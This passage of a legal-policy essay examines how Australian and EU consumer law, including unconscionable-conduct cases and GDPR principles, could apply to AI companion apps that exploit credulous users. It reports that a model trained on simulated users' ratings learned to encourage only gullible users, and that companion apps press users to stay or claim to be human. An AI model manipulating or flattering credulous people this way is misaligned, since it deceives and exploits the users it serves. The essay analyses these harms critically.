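That test would favour credulous users, but the High Court later took a stricter view. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a compulsive gambler who had lost $20.5 million at a casino argued that it had exploited his addiction. The court required actual knowledge of the special disadvantage, or wilful ignorance of it, and said that indifference to the customer's interests was not enough. The provider of an AI companion could rely on this decision to defend a claim by a user who can't stop buying virtual gifts, unless someone at the company knew of his compulsion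 or deliberately avoided finding out.

Knowing that a customer is vulnerable doesn't settle every case. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019) concerned a storekeeper who sold goods, mostly used cars, on credit to Aboriginal customers in a remote part of South Australia. They gave him their bank cards and PINs, and he withdrew their wages and benefits as the money arrived. He dealt with them face to face, so the dispute was not about whether he had noticed their poverty or lack of education. Justice Edelman, who dissented, later described sales made without proper accounts, at up to three times market value, to people who could not read or count.

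By four votes to three, the High Court found no unconscionable conduct. The majority gave weight to the fact that the customers generally understood the basic arrangement, chose it and found it convenient. The arrangement also suited customs of sharing money within families, because a customer whose money had gone to the store could more easily refuse relatives who asked for it.

A provider would cite *Kobelt* in Case A, since the man likes his companion and pays willingly. His lawyer would reply that Kobelt's customers knew they were buying a car, whereas someone who thinks a woman is writing to him has not chosen the arrangement in the same sense. *Kobelt* is a much bigger obstacle to a claim by a user who knows that the companion is a program and depends on it anyway.

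### The college that removed its safeguards

*Productivity Partners* concerned the statutory version of the doctrine, section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which bans unconscionable conduct in trade. Captain Cook College sold online diplomas costing up to $20,000. The government paid the fees, and students who had not withdrawn two weeks after a unit began owed the government that money plus 20%, even if they never opened a lesson.

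The college found students through agents who earned commission only if a student stayed past that deadline. Some agents misled people or signed up people who couldn't read well enough to study. As a safeguard, college staff phoned each applicant about 48 hours after the application, when the agent was not there, to check that they understood the debt. The college also withdrew students who never logged in and didn't answer calls.

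Agents complained that all this was too difficult, and enrolments fell. In September 2015 the college let agents start the call while they were with the applicant, and it stopped withdrawing people it couldn't reach. It enrolled 1,316 people in the ten months before the change and 7,324 in the three months after. Among those who stayed past the first deadline, the share who never logged in rose from 27.9% to 86.5%. The college kept $7.4 million in fees from the earlier group and $54 million from the later one.

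The college argued that it had never wanted its agents to misbehave, and that increasing a risk is not unconscionable unless the company intends the harm. All seven judges dismissed its appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that a court can take account of a reasonably foreseeable increase in risk even if the company did not intend the harm. They added that these were hardly "risks" in the ordinary sense, since the college knew the misconduct was happening all the time.

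Two features of section 21 would help credulous users of AI assistants. It can apply to a system of conduct even if no one identifies a particular person who suffered from it, so a regulator could avoid having to define credulous people as a group. It also may not require claimants to show special disadvantage. A lower appeal court has accepted that they don't need to, but the High Court has not settled the point, according to JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight*.

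### Keeping a design after the tests come back

Suppose the companion provider tests a monthly message telling users that a program writes everything the companion says. Among older users who get it, the share who believe a human is writing to them falls from 4% to 1%. Their renewals also fall, so the provider drops the message. This is close to what the college did, because the provider removed a working safeguard for revenue.

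The comparison is weaker if the provider never had a safeguard to remove, but surveys older users, learns that 4% are mistaken, and changes nothing. The trial judge in the college's case treated the college's change and the reasons for it as part of the circumstances. Without such a change, a regulator loses its best evidence of motive. But section 21 bans unconscionable conduct, and conduct includes continuing to sell a product. The survey would still show that the harm was foreseeable from the day the results arrived.

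A provider that tried a warning and found that it didn't work would be in a better position than either. The trial judge said the situation would have been "quite different" if the college had tried to protect students and misjudged how, so a provider should gain something from testing its warnings honestly. It would gain less from safeguards that exist only in its documents. The college listed seven precautions, including training for agents and a register of complaints, but the courts found no evidence that any of its officers believed these precautions protected students. A general notice that AI can make mistakes might help no more if the provider's own data showed that users ignored it.

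The provider's best argument for distinguishing its case is that its users suffer less harm. The college's students owed thousands of dollars for courses most of them never opened, whereas a companion user pays $20 and gets conversation every evening. The share of people affected is also much smaller, at 4% of older subscribers compared with 86.5% at the college. Conduct breaches section 21 only if it falls so far outside accepted commercial behaviour that it offends conscience, and a court might well decide that this conduct does not. MinterEllison, a law firm, reports in *Contentious AI* that Australia's parliament has been considering a bill to ban unfair trading practices, which could fit such a case better.

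An employee who sees the test results may also be personally liable. Blake Wills, an executive of the college's parent company, argued that he hadn't known the conduct was unconscionable, but the High Court held that he needed to know only the facts that made it so. He had chaired the meeting that discussed the changes and had read the reports on enrolment. A product manager who had read what the monthly message did and approved its removal would have trouble defending herself by saying that nobody had told her it was wrong.

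### When nobody decided to exploit anyone

The college's managers made a decision, whereas the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage only the gullible users without being told to. If a product on sale did the same, a court would have to decide whether its behaviour counted as the company's.

The answer is fairly clear for false statements. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard the case of a grieving Air Canada passenger whom the airline's chatbot had wrongly told he could claim a discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. According to MinterEllison, it held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger didn't have to check its answer against the rest of the website. This was only a small claim, but Australia's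 consumer regulator takes the same position and warns businesses that they can't avoid liability by blaming an algorithm, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026).

Knowledge and intention are harder to attribute. The nearest authority is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update part of its system. As a result, B2C2's trading software sold currency to two other customers at about 250 times the market price, in 13 trades. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

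Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 couldn't profit from it. That defence depended partly on what B2C2 knew, but only its software had taken part in the trades. The majority held that for a deterministic program, one that does exactly what its programmer wrote, the court should ask what the programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that the trial court had considered the programmer's state of mind only when he wrote the software. The appeal judges also considered his state of mind from then up to the moment of each contract.

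According to Cheong and Zou's *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (2025), the doctrine could therefore apply either if the programmer designed the software to exploit somebody's mistake, or if the programmer or user later learned of the mistake and let the software keep running to exploit it. Neither had happened, so B2C2 won.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood from the circumstances. He thought that anyone looking at the prices would have seen at once that a computer system had broken down.

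*Quoine* was about contracts between traders, and consumer law often requires less knowledge. The two approaches in *Quoine* would still lead to different results for an AI companion that learned to exploit gullible users. If a court asked what the programmers knew, the provider would be safe at first, because the programmers had only trained the model to earn good ratings. It would lose that protection if an employee read an internal report about the behaviour and the company kept the model running, but a provider that never investigated would stay protected. If a court followed Mance and asked what a reasonable provider would have seen in the same conversations, refusing to look would be no defence.

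The majority also left open how its rule would apply to systems that learn, because their programmers don't determine each output. Cheong and Zou think unconscionability suits such systems better than the law of mistake, and they point to the Australian idea of a system of conduct.

In *Productivity Partners*, Justice Edelman explained how that idea could apply to software. A court can treat a company as acting through a system that senior people authorised, including through the "actions of automated processes" that arise from it. The court can also find the company's intention in that system, without proof that any employee held it. Edelman drew on the work of Elise Bant, a law professor who argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) and elsewhere that a company's systems can reveal its state of mind.

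But Edelman defined intention narrowly. A company intends a result if it chose that result as an end or as a means to one, and foreseeing the result is only evidence of that choice. He concluded that the college had chosen to enrol more unsuitable students as a means to more profit. A provider that trained its model on users' ratings to make its product more popular chose to use the ratings, but it is harder to say that it chose to flatter credulous users. If it discovered the flattery, saw that it raised revenue and retrained the model the same way, the argument that it intended the flattery would be much stronger.

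Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a report of a mental state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it to manage risk and allocate blame. Their argument makes it easier to hold a company responsible when its assistant acts as if it were manipulating someone. Courts would still have to decide which of a model's behaviours to impute to the company, since a company that trained its model carefully and met a rare failure is less blameworthy than one that ignored the same failure for a year.

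Other countries may not follow Edelman. Ben Chester Cheong writes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that English law has no stable framework for wrongs that come from a company's systems rather than an identifiable person. A claimant in London might find the group test easier to use, because under it the provider's state of mind matters only if the effect was unforeseeable.

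### Finding 20,000 people among a million

Suppose a regulator requires a provider to identify individual credulous users, rather than only foresee that a group of users may be credulous. The provider has a million users, of whom 20,000 (2%) are highly credulous. It builds a detector that reads conversations, catches 90% of the highly credulous users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

Suppose 20,000 of a provider's one million users are credulous, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of them and 95% of everyone else. It catches 18,000 credulous users and misses 2,000, but it also wrongly flags 49,000 other users. Only 27% of the 67,000 people it flags are credulous. This share is low despite the detector's high accuracy because there are 49 ordinary users for every credulous one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the credulous users do.

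The provider could make the detector stricter, or ask each flagged person a question, such as who writes the companion's messages. The table assumes that the question misclassifies people as often as the detector does, and that it misclassifies different people.

| Method | Credulous users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right | Credulous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
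| Original detector | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 2,000 |
| Stricter detector (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 12,000 | 4,900 | 71% | 8,000 |
| Original detector plus a question | 16,200 | 2,450 | 87% | 3,800 |

The stricter setting is right more often but misses four times as many credulous users. Asking the question is more accurate and misses fewer of them, but it optimistically assumes that users will answer sincerely. A user who enjoys staying in character might flirt convincingly in the chat and then answer "she does" to the question. Companion apps invite people to play along with a fiction, so it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a user believes it or is pretending.

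These figures depend on the share of a product's users who are credulous. If 20% of an app's users were credulous, 82% of the people the original detector flagged would be too. To measure the detector's accuracy, the provider would also need a sample of users whose beliefs it already knew, probably from a questionnaire, and the most confused users might be the least likely to fill one in.

A flag from the original detector means roughly a one-in-four chance that the user is credulous. That is far short of "reasonable certainty" on any ordinary reading, and it probably isn't actual knowledge either, so *Kakavas* would protect the provider unless it deliberately avoided finding out more. But a flag would easily raise the possibility of weakness in a reasonable person's mind, which was enough for Mason in *Amadio*. A provider's lawyers might therefore advise against building the detector, because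 each flag could become evidence against the provider. A legislature that wanted providers to identify credulous users could specify that a flag used only to protect a user would not count against the provider.

### What a wrong flag costs

How much a mistaken flag matters depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider shows a reminder that the companion is a program, the 49,000 flagged users who are not credulous lose a few seconds, and some feel patronised. The reminder is worth sending if it helps each of the 18,000 credulous users more than about 2.7 times as much as it bothers each of the others, which seems likely.

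Mistakes do more harm if the provider freezes purchases or phones an emergency contact. A woman who writes romantic fiction with her companion, knowing exactly what it is, would resent a call to her son. Having an employee read flagged chats before anyone acts would reduce such mistakes, but a stranger would then read the private conversations of 49,000 wrongly flagged people. Errors might also be more common for some groups. Someone writing in a second language, for example, may phrase things literally and seem more trusting than he is.

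Data-protection law limits how a provider may detect credulous users, even when its motive is good. *The Perfect Match?* (Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna, 2017) sets out the main principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, generally may not reuse data for an incompatible purpose, must collect no more than it needs, and must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data.

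Each principle causes difficulty here. The man in Case A shared his thoughts with a companion, and using them to score his credulity is a different purpose. The provider could ask for consent, but a person who agrees to everything would agree to this too. It might instead rely on its legitimate interests. A regulator would weigh these against users' rights and could accept a short protective check. Minimisation is harder to satisfy, because the detector has to process a million people's conversations to flag 67,000 people. Accuracy is also a problem if the provider stores the label "credulous" on the files of 49,000 people who are not. If the detector looked for signs of dementia, the result could also count as health data, which has stricter rules under the GDPR.

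The answer depends partly on whether the provider has to store anything about the user. An assistant already has to process a message to answer it. If the man writes that he has bought his companion a train ticket, the reply could tell him that nobody will be on the train, and the provider wouldn't need to keep a score of his credulity.

CIPL (2026), a privacy policy think tank, argues that laws protecting consumers by category of vulnerability, such as age or health, risk conflicting with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act. This is a reasonable objection to a duty to know each user's weakness, but it applies much less to the group standard, because a provider can meet that standard with an anonymous survey.

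### The same list in other hands

A list of 67,000 people who are probably easier to persuade than average is valuable to anyone selling something. Helberger and colleagues warned in 2017 that companies could use profiles to find and exploit people's weaknesses, for example by working out the best time of day to advertise beauty products.

A detector too inaccurate to justify phoning a user's family can still be very useful to a seller who wants to exploit credulous users. Suppose an advertiser wants to sell a worthless memory course for $200. About 2% of all users are highly credulous, compared with 27% of those the detector flags, so advertising only to flagged users makes each advertisement about 13 times more likely to reach a highly credulous person. The 49,000 people flagged by mistake matter little to the advertiser, because they ignore the offer.

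The GDPR distinguishes to some extent between scoring users' credulity to protect them and using the score for advertising. Helberger and colleagues explain that a company typically needs consent to share data with others for targeted marketing, whereas some other uses can rest on its legitimate interests. Purpose limitation should also stop a provider from building a score to protect people and then passing it to the advertising team. But users can't see which systems use the score. Engineers might also include it in the user data they train the model on, and a model rewarded for revenue could learn to use it without anyone on the advertising team asking. An inspector would have to trace where the score went inside the company and check whether the people it flagged later saw more offers than other users.

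## Should the law protect vulnerable people or restrict exploitative products?

Providers can identify credulous users only if those users differ from everyone else, and in some respects they may not. In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. Experts misunderstand digital products too. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) mentions internal Google messages from an American lawsuit showing that employees who had worked on the company's privacy settings often didn't understand them.

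If most people misunderstand a product, the usual division between average and vulnerable consumers stops working. The mistaken users are no longer a distinct group, and the average consumer, whom judges expect to notice the mistake, may be making it too. Some mistakes are less common, though. Only about 17% of US adults think some current AIs are sentient, and probably far fewer believe an AI companion is a human being.

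### Does the average consumer exist?

One can read "the average consumer" as a description of real buyers or as a standard of care that buyers ought to meet.

Suppose 60% of a companion app's users believe that an employee reads every conversation and would call for help in an emergency. If "average consumer" describes the typical user, a provider that encouraged this belief has misled the average consumer. If news coverage then cut the figure to 30%, the same sales page could become lawful, although an app with a million users would still have 300,000 mistaken ones. If "average consumer" is instead a standard of care, neither percentage determines whether the page is lawful. A judge could hold that a careful person would have read the notice, which would put most of the public below the "average".

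The descriptive reading protects people who make common mistakes, but it requires a survey in every case. It does not protect unusually credulous people, who are below average by definition. The other reading is more predictable, but judges who use it can make assumptions that don't match how people behave.

EU judges mix the two. In *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice described a "notional, typical consumer" but added that the test isn't "merely a theoretical exercise". Hinrichs and De Hert compare this with the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch's view that lawmakers can't write rules for actual individuals, so they must imagine one and keep adjusting that imagined person to social reality. They call the judgment a cautious adjustment and note that the Court did not ask whether vulnerability might be everybody's normal condition.

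In *Teekanne*, a food-labelling case, the EU Court of Justice accepted that a correct list of ingredients may not stop the pictures on a package from misleading people. A lawyer could argue by analogy that one accurate line about AI doesn't stop a companion profile with a photograph, a job and a home city from misleading users.

### Vulnerable by design

Helberger and colleagues want to abandon the idea that vulnerable consumers are the exception. They start from the philosopher Joel Anderson's definition, which says that a person is vulnerable to the extent that she can't prevent things that would undermine what matters to her. By this definition, her vulnerability depends on what other people can do to her as well as on her own abilities. The legal theorist Martha Fineman had already argued that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone has a body that can be hurt. Helberger and colleagues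 add that online sellers can find, or even create, weaknesses in any customer.

Their example is *Pokémon Go*, a free phone game in which players collect creatures and can buy "incubators" to hatch them from eggs. The developer, Niantic, can change which creatures hatch, see how incubator sales respond, and then announce a limited-time event with a bulk discount. This can work even on players who are neither old nor gullible. The provider of a companion app could run the same kind of experiment to find out when in a conversation users are most likely to buy a virtual gift.

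They also argue that a seller's power grows as the relationship lasts, because the seller learns more about the customer and the customer finds it harder to leave. Economists call this a situational monopoly, in which rivals exist but the customer isn't really free to choose them. Someone whose AI companion remembers two years of conversations could download another, but the new one would know nothing about him. Trust makes the problem worse, because a system that adapts to its users can learn what makes them trust it without becoming any more reliable.

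Helberger and colleagues distinguish being open to exploitation, which they think nearly all online consumers are, from actually being exploited. They accept that a naive user runs a higher risk than a technically skilled one. In their view, a seller acts unfairly when it uses a customer's weaknesses to change what she does, not merely by holding a detailed profile of her.

The evidence for AI companions is mixed. Rauh and colleagues created new accounts and found dozens of dark patterns per app, which supports the idea that the weakness lies in the design. But if these tactics appear within minutes, the apps don't need a detailed profile to use them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a companion's influence grows over months, the part of the theory that matters most for long-term subscribers. De Freitas and colleagues compared only five minutes of chat with fifteen.

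Helberger and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable-group test is unsuitable, because an exception that covered everyone would become the rule. They would instead prohibit particular practices, such as using psychological profiles to put emotional pressure on buyers, or using data to discourage people from switching to a rival. They would also keep the word "manipulation" out of the law because it implies intent, and they think regulators spent most of a century removing the need to prove intent.

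### Does universal vulnerability help the people most at risk?

Goanta, a law professor at Utrecht, accepts in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* that even a well-educated consumer is no match for a large platform, but argues that if anyone online counts as vulnerable, the label no longer identifies who needs extra protection. Goanta says children, people with addictions and people with low digital literacy will always need more protection than others, and attention to everybody's individual circumstances could crowd out rules made for them.

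The objection to treating every user as vulnerable is serious for users who understand AI poorly. If every user counts as vulnerable, an authority with a small staff will probably choose its cases by the number of complaints, and a man who is happily mistaken about his AI companion doesn't complain.

Goanta also fears that lower courts in different countries would each develop their own view of who was vulnerable and when, leaving businesses unable to tell how to comply. She argues that profiling can't settle who is vulnerable, because nobody can reliably infer a person's susceptibility from online behaviour. These objections count against changing the benchmark case by case, but they are much weaker against the list of prohibited practices that Helberger and colleagues prefer, because sellers can check the list to see what is banned.

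Her last objection is that lawyers have become too interested in interfaces, when much of the harm comes from people who lie, such as influencers who hide that a company is paying them and whose followers believe them because they feel they know them. That is a good point about social media, where the influencer and the app are separate. In a companion app, the character the user feels he knows is part of the product, so rules about the product's design also cover the persuader.

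Goanta would build on *Compass Banca* instead of inventing a new benchmark. That would help with mistakes most people make, but it would do little for Case A.

### A duty not to exploit, and who has to prove it

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, asks legislators in its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* to redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. It also wants fairness "by design and by default" to become part of sellers' duty of professional diligence.

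In a policy brief from May 2026, Albert, Sax and Helberger propose a stricter version of professional diligence called "digital professional diligence". A trader would breach it by exploiting a digital asymmetry, meaning a company's advantage in power and information over its users. At present, professional diligence depends partly on honest market practice, which is an awkward standard where bad practice is normal. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) cites a Commission study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. Under the proposed duty, a companion provider couldn't defend a tactic by pointing out that competitors use it too.

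Both groups also want to shift the burden of proof to providers. Suppose a user complains that his AI companion became more demanding whenever he mentioned being alone. He has only his own chats, while the provider has every user's chats, its training records and the results of its experiments. If the burden were reversed, the provider would have to explain the pattern and produce the evidence. Osborne Clarke points to a precedent in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which eases the burden of proof for claimants in technically complex cases.

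Much depends on when businesses must prove compliance. BEUC would require it once consumers signal possible misconduct. Albert and colleagues quote earlier academic work that would first require "an indication of an unfair commercial practice", but their own demands are broader and would have traders show that their designs don't exploit vulnerability. A provider can explain one suspicious pattern, but it would find it much harder to prove that a system producing millions of different replies never exploits anyone, and a small company might not be able to afford to try.

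### Adults and their own mistakes

The main argument against such laws is that adults are entitled to buy things other people find foolish. If someone spends $20 a month on horoscopes, most people would think it wrong to stop him for his own good, and an AI companion could be a better purchase. Roeingh describes the appeal as something that is always there, always listening and never too busy to talk. One in five people in CIP's surveys would rely on AI for emotional support while knowing that it isn't "genuine". Reports like these can't show whether companions leave lonely people better off after a year. On this view, though, users don't have to prove that a companion is good for them, just as they wouldn't have to for a hobby.

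Regulators can easily slip into judging such choices. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of time lost. Counting an evening as lost means deciding that the user would rather have spent it differently. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing ways to hold their attention for longer than they intended. That reply works for a user who meant to stop at ten o'clock and didn't, but not for one who meant to talk all evening.

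The freedom argument is also much weaker when the choice rests on a false belief. John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of personal liberty, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But Mill thought the man should decide for himself if there is only a risk of injury and he knows about it. The man in Case A is closer to the unwarned man until he learns what his companion is. If he then wants to carry on, Mill's argument supports letting him.

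Special protection can also humiliate people. To win under the vulnerable-group test, a claimant has to persuade a judge that he is unusually gullible or that his mind is failing, possibly in front of his children. Many people would rather lose the $20 a month than go through that.

Providers may also respond to special duties by refusing to serve the people they owe them to. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, and a provider's lawyers put the expected legal cost of serving a customer flagged as credulous at $300 a year. The provider would then make more money by closing the account. Using the detector in the earlier example, it would close 67,000 of its million accounts. Of these, 49,000 would belong to people who understood the product, and some of the other 18,000 customers would lose their main source of company.

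If a rule meant to protect vulnerable people leads a careful provider to exclude them, they might move to a careless one and be worse off. De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps press users to stay far more often than others.

### What industry accepts and what it resists

Industry groups focus on privacy and uncertainty. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports that participants at a Brussels meeting that September objected that companies would have to learn more about their users. CCIA later made the same objection to the proposal itself. CIPL's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) adds that companies might have less reason to adopt privacy-enhancing technologies, because these would hide the information they needed to check who was vulnerable.

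CIPL proposes instead to define and prohibit unfair conduct, including "exploitative engagement loops" and interfaces that materially impair people's ability to decide for themselves. Helberger and colleagues propose something similar, but the two sides disagree about what must be proved. CIPL wants enforcement to target "demonstrable harm", and its examples include personalisation that intentionally bypasses what the user wants. BEUC wants the law to cover unfair practices regardless of the harm they may cause, and Helberger and colleagues reject any requirement of intent.

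For AI assistants, this difference is larger than it looks. A rule limited to intentional conduct would miss a product that learned to exploit gullible users without being designed to, as Williams and colleagues' model did in simulation. It is also hard to show that an AI companion has harmed a user who is content with it.

Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) are more cautious than BEUC in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*. They wrote it for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, TikTok, Snapchat and Tencent, though they alone are responsible for its views. They would keep the average consumer standard and write the lesson of *Compass Banca* into the new law's preamble. Like Goanta, they think calling all online consumers vulnerable would make the concept legally irrelevant. But they accept that vulnerability can depend on a person's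 situation, and they would say so in the legislation.

They also reject a separate duty of fairness by design because they doubt that anyone could enforce such a vague duty. Courts would instead consider a trader's design choices when judging its professional diligence. A companion provider that had ignored its own tests could still lose under this approach, but the authority would have to prove the other elements of an unfair practice.

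Busch and colleagues went further on advertising than the Commission eventually did. They recommended banning personalised advertising that exploits a consumer's vulnerabilities, including temporary ones, so the idea has support beyond campaigners.

### Who pays when the rule is wrong

Legislators will get some of these rules wrong, so it is worth asking who would bear the cost of the error.

| Rule | Who pays if it protects too little | Who pays if it protects too much |
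|---|---|---|
| Extra protection for people the provider identifies as vulnerable | Vulnerable people whom the provider misses | People with a wrong label, who lose privacy or access |
| Ban on a feature or tactic | Users who meet a tactic that isn't on the list | Everyone who would have enjoyed the feature |
| Cap on spending | People who can't afford even the capped amount | People who knowingly want to spend more |
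| Feature off by default | Mistaken users who turn it on | Everyone else, who has to change a setting |
| Testing before release | Users whom the tests failed to represent | The provider, and users who wait longer or pay more |

Whether a restriction is worthwhile also depends on how many users are mistaken about the product. Suppose 2% of a companion app's users are badly mistaken, which leaves 49 other users for every mistaken one. A regulator is considering a rule about companions that ask for virtual gifts. If the rule makes the feature off by default, turning it on might take each of the others 50 cents' worth of time, so the rule has to save each mistaken user more than $24.50 to be worthwhile. If the regulator bans the feature, and each of the others would have got $20 of enjoyment from it, the ban has to save each mistaken user more than $980.

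If half of all users are mistaken, the ban only has to save each of them more than $20. How common misunderstanding is therefore matters a good deal, even to someone with no interest in theories of vulnerability. This calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, which understates the case for protecting poor users.

A 2003 paper by the economist Colin Camerer and others, which Hinrichs and De Hert cite, gave the name "asymmetric paternalism" to rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and place little burden on everyone else. Defaults are the standard example, but they work only if mistaken users don't change them. If half the mistaken users in the example turned the gift requests on, the rule would have to save each of the others $49. An AI companion can ask its user to change a setting and sound hurt if the user refuses. Busch and colleagues would require firms to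 build in enough friction to make people pause before changing a safe default.

A cap, like the British limit on payday-loan charges, works regardless of what the customer understood, but a legislator has to choose one number for everyone. A cap of $100 a month on virtual gifts would not help a pensioner who can spare $30, and it would annoy a well-paid enthusiast. Busch and colleagues suggest letting people set spending and activity limits for the whole device, which service providers could then rely on. Those limits would also cover a user who splits his spending between two companion apps. The pensioner would still have to set the limit himself or accept one that somebody else chose.

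Testing before release puts more of the cost on the provider, which has the best information and can spread the cost across its customers. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that emerges only over time. A two-week trial couldn't reveal a dependence that takes a year to develop, but it could find problems that appear sooner. A provider could create simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, make some of them gullible, and check whether the companion treats them differently. This would use research on credulous people without profiling any real person.

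Rules about products can therefore provide some of the protection that rules about vulnerable people provide poorly. If the law forbade AI companions from insisting that they are human, even in role-play, Thongbue Wongbandue would have had the same protection whether or not anyone at Meta knew about his stroke. Such a rule would also mean unwanted interruptions for users who know they are reading fiction.

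No rule of this kind would be enough for a user who has seen every notice and still believes in his companion. The app has to respond to him individually, whatever its default settings.
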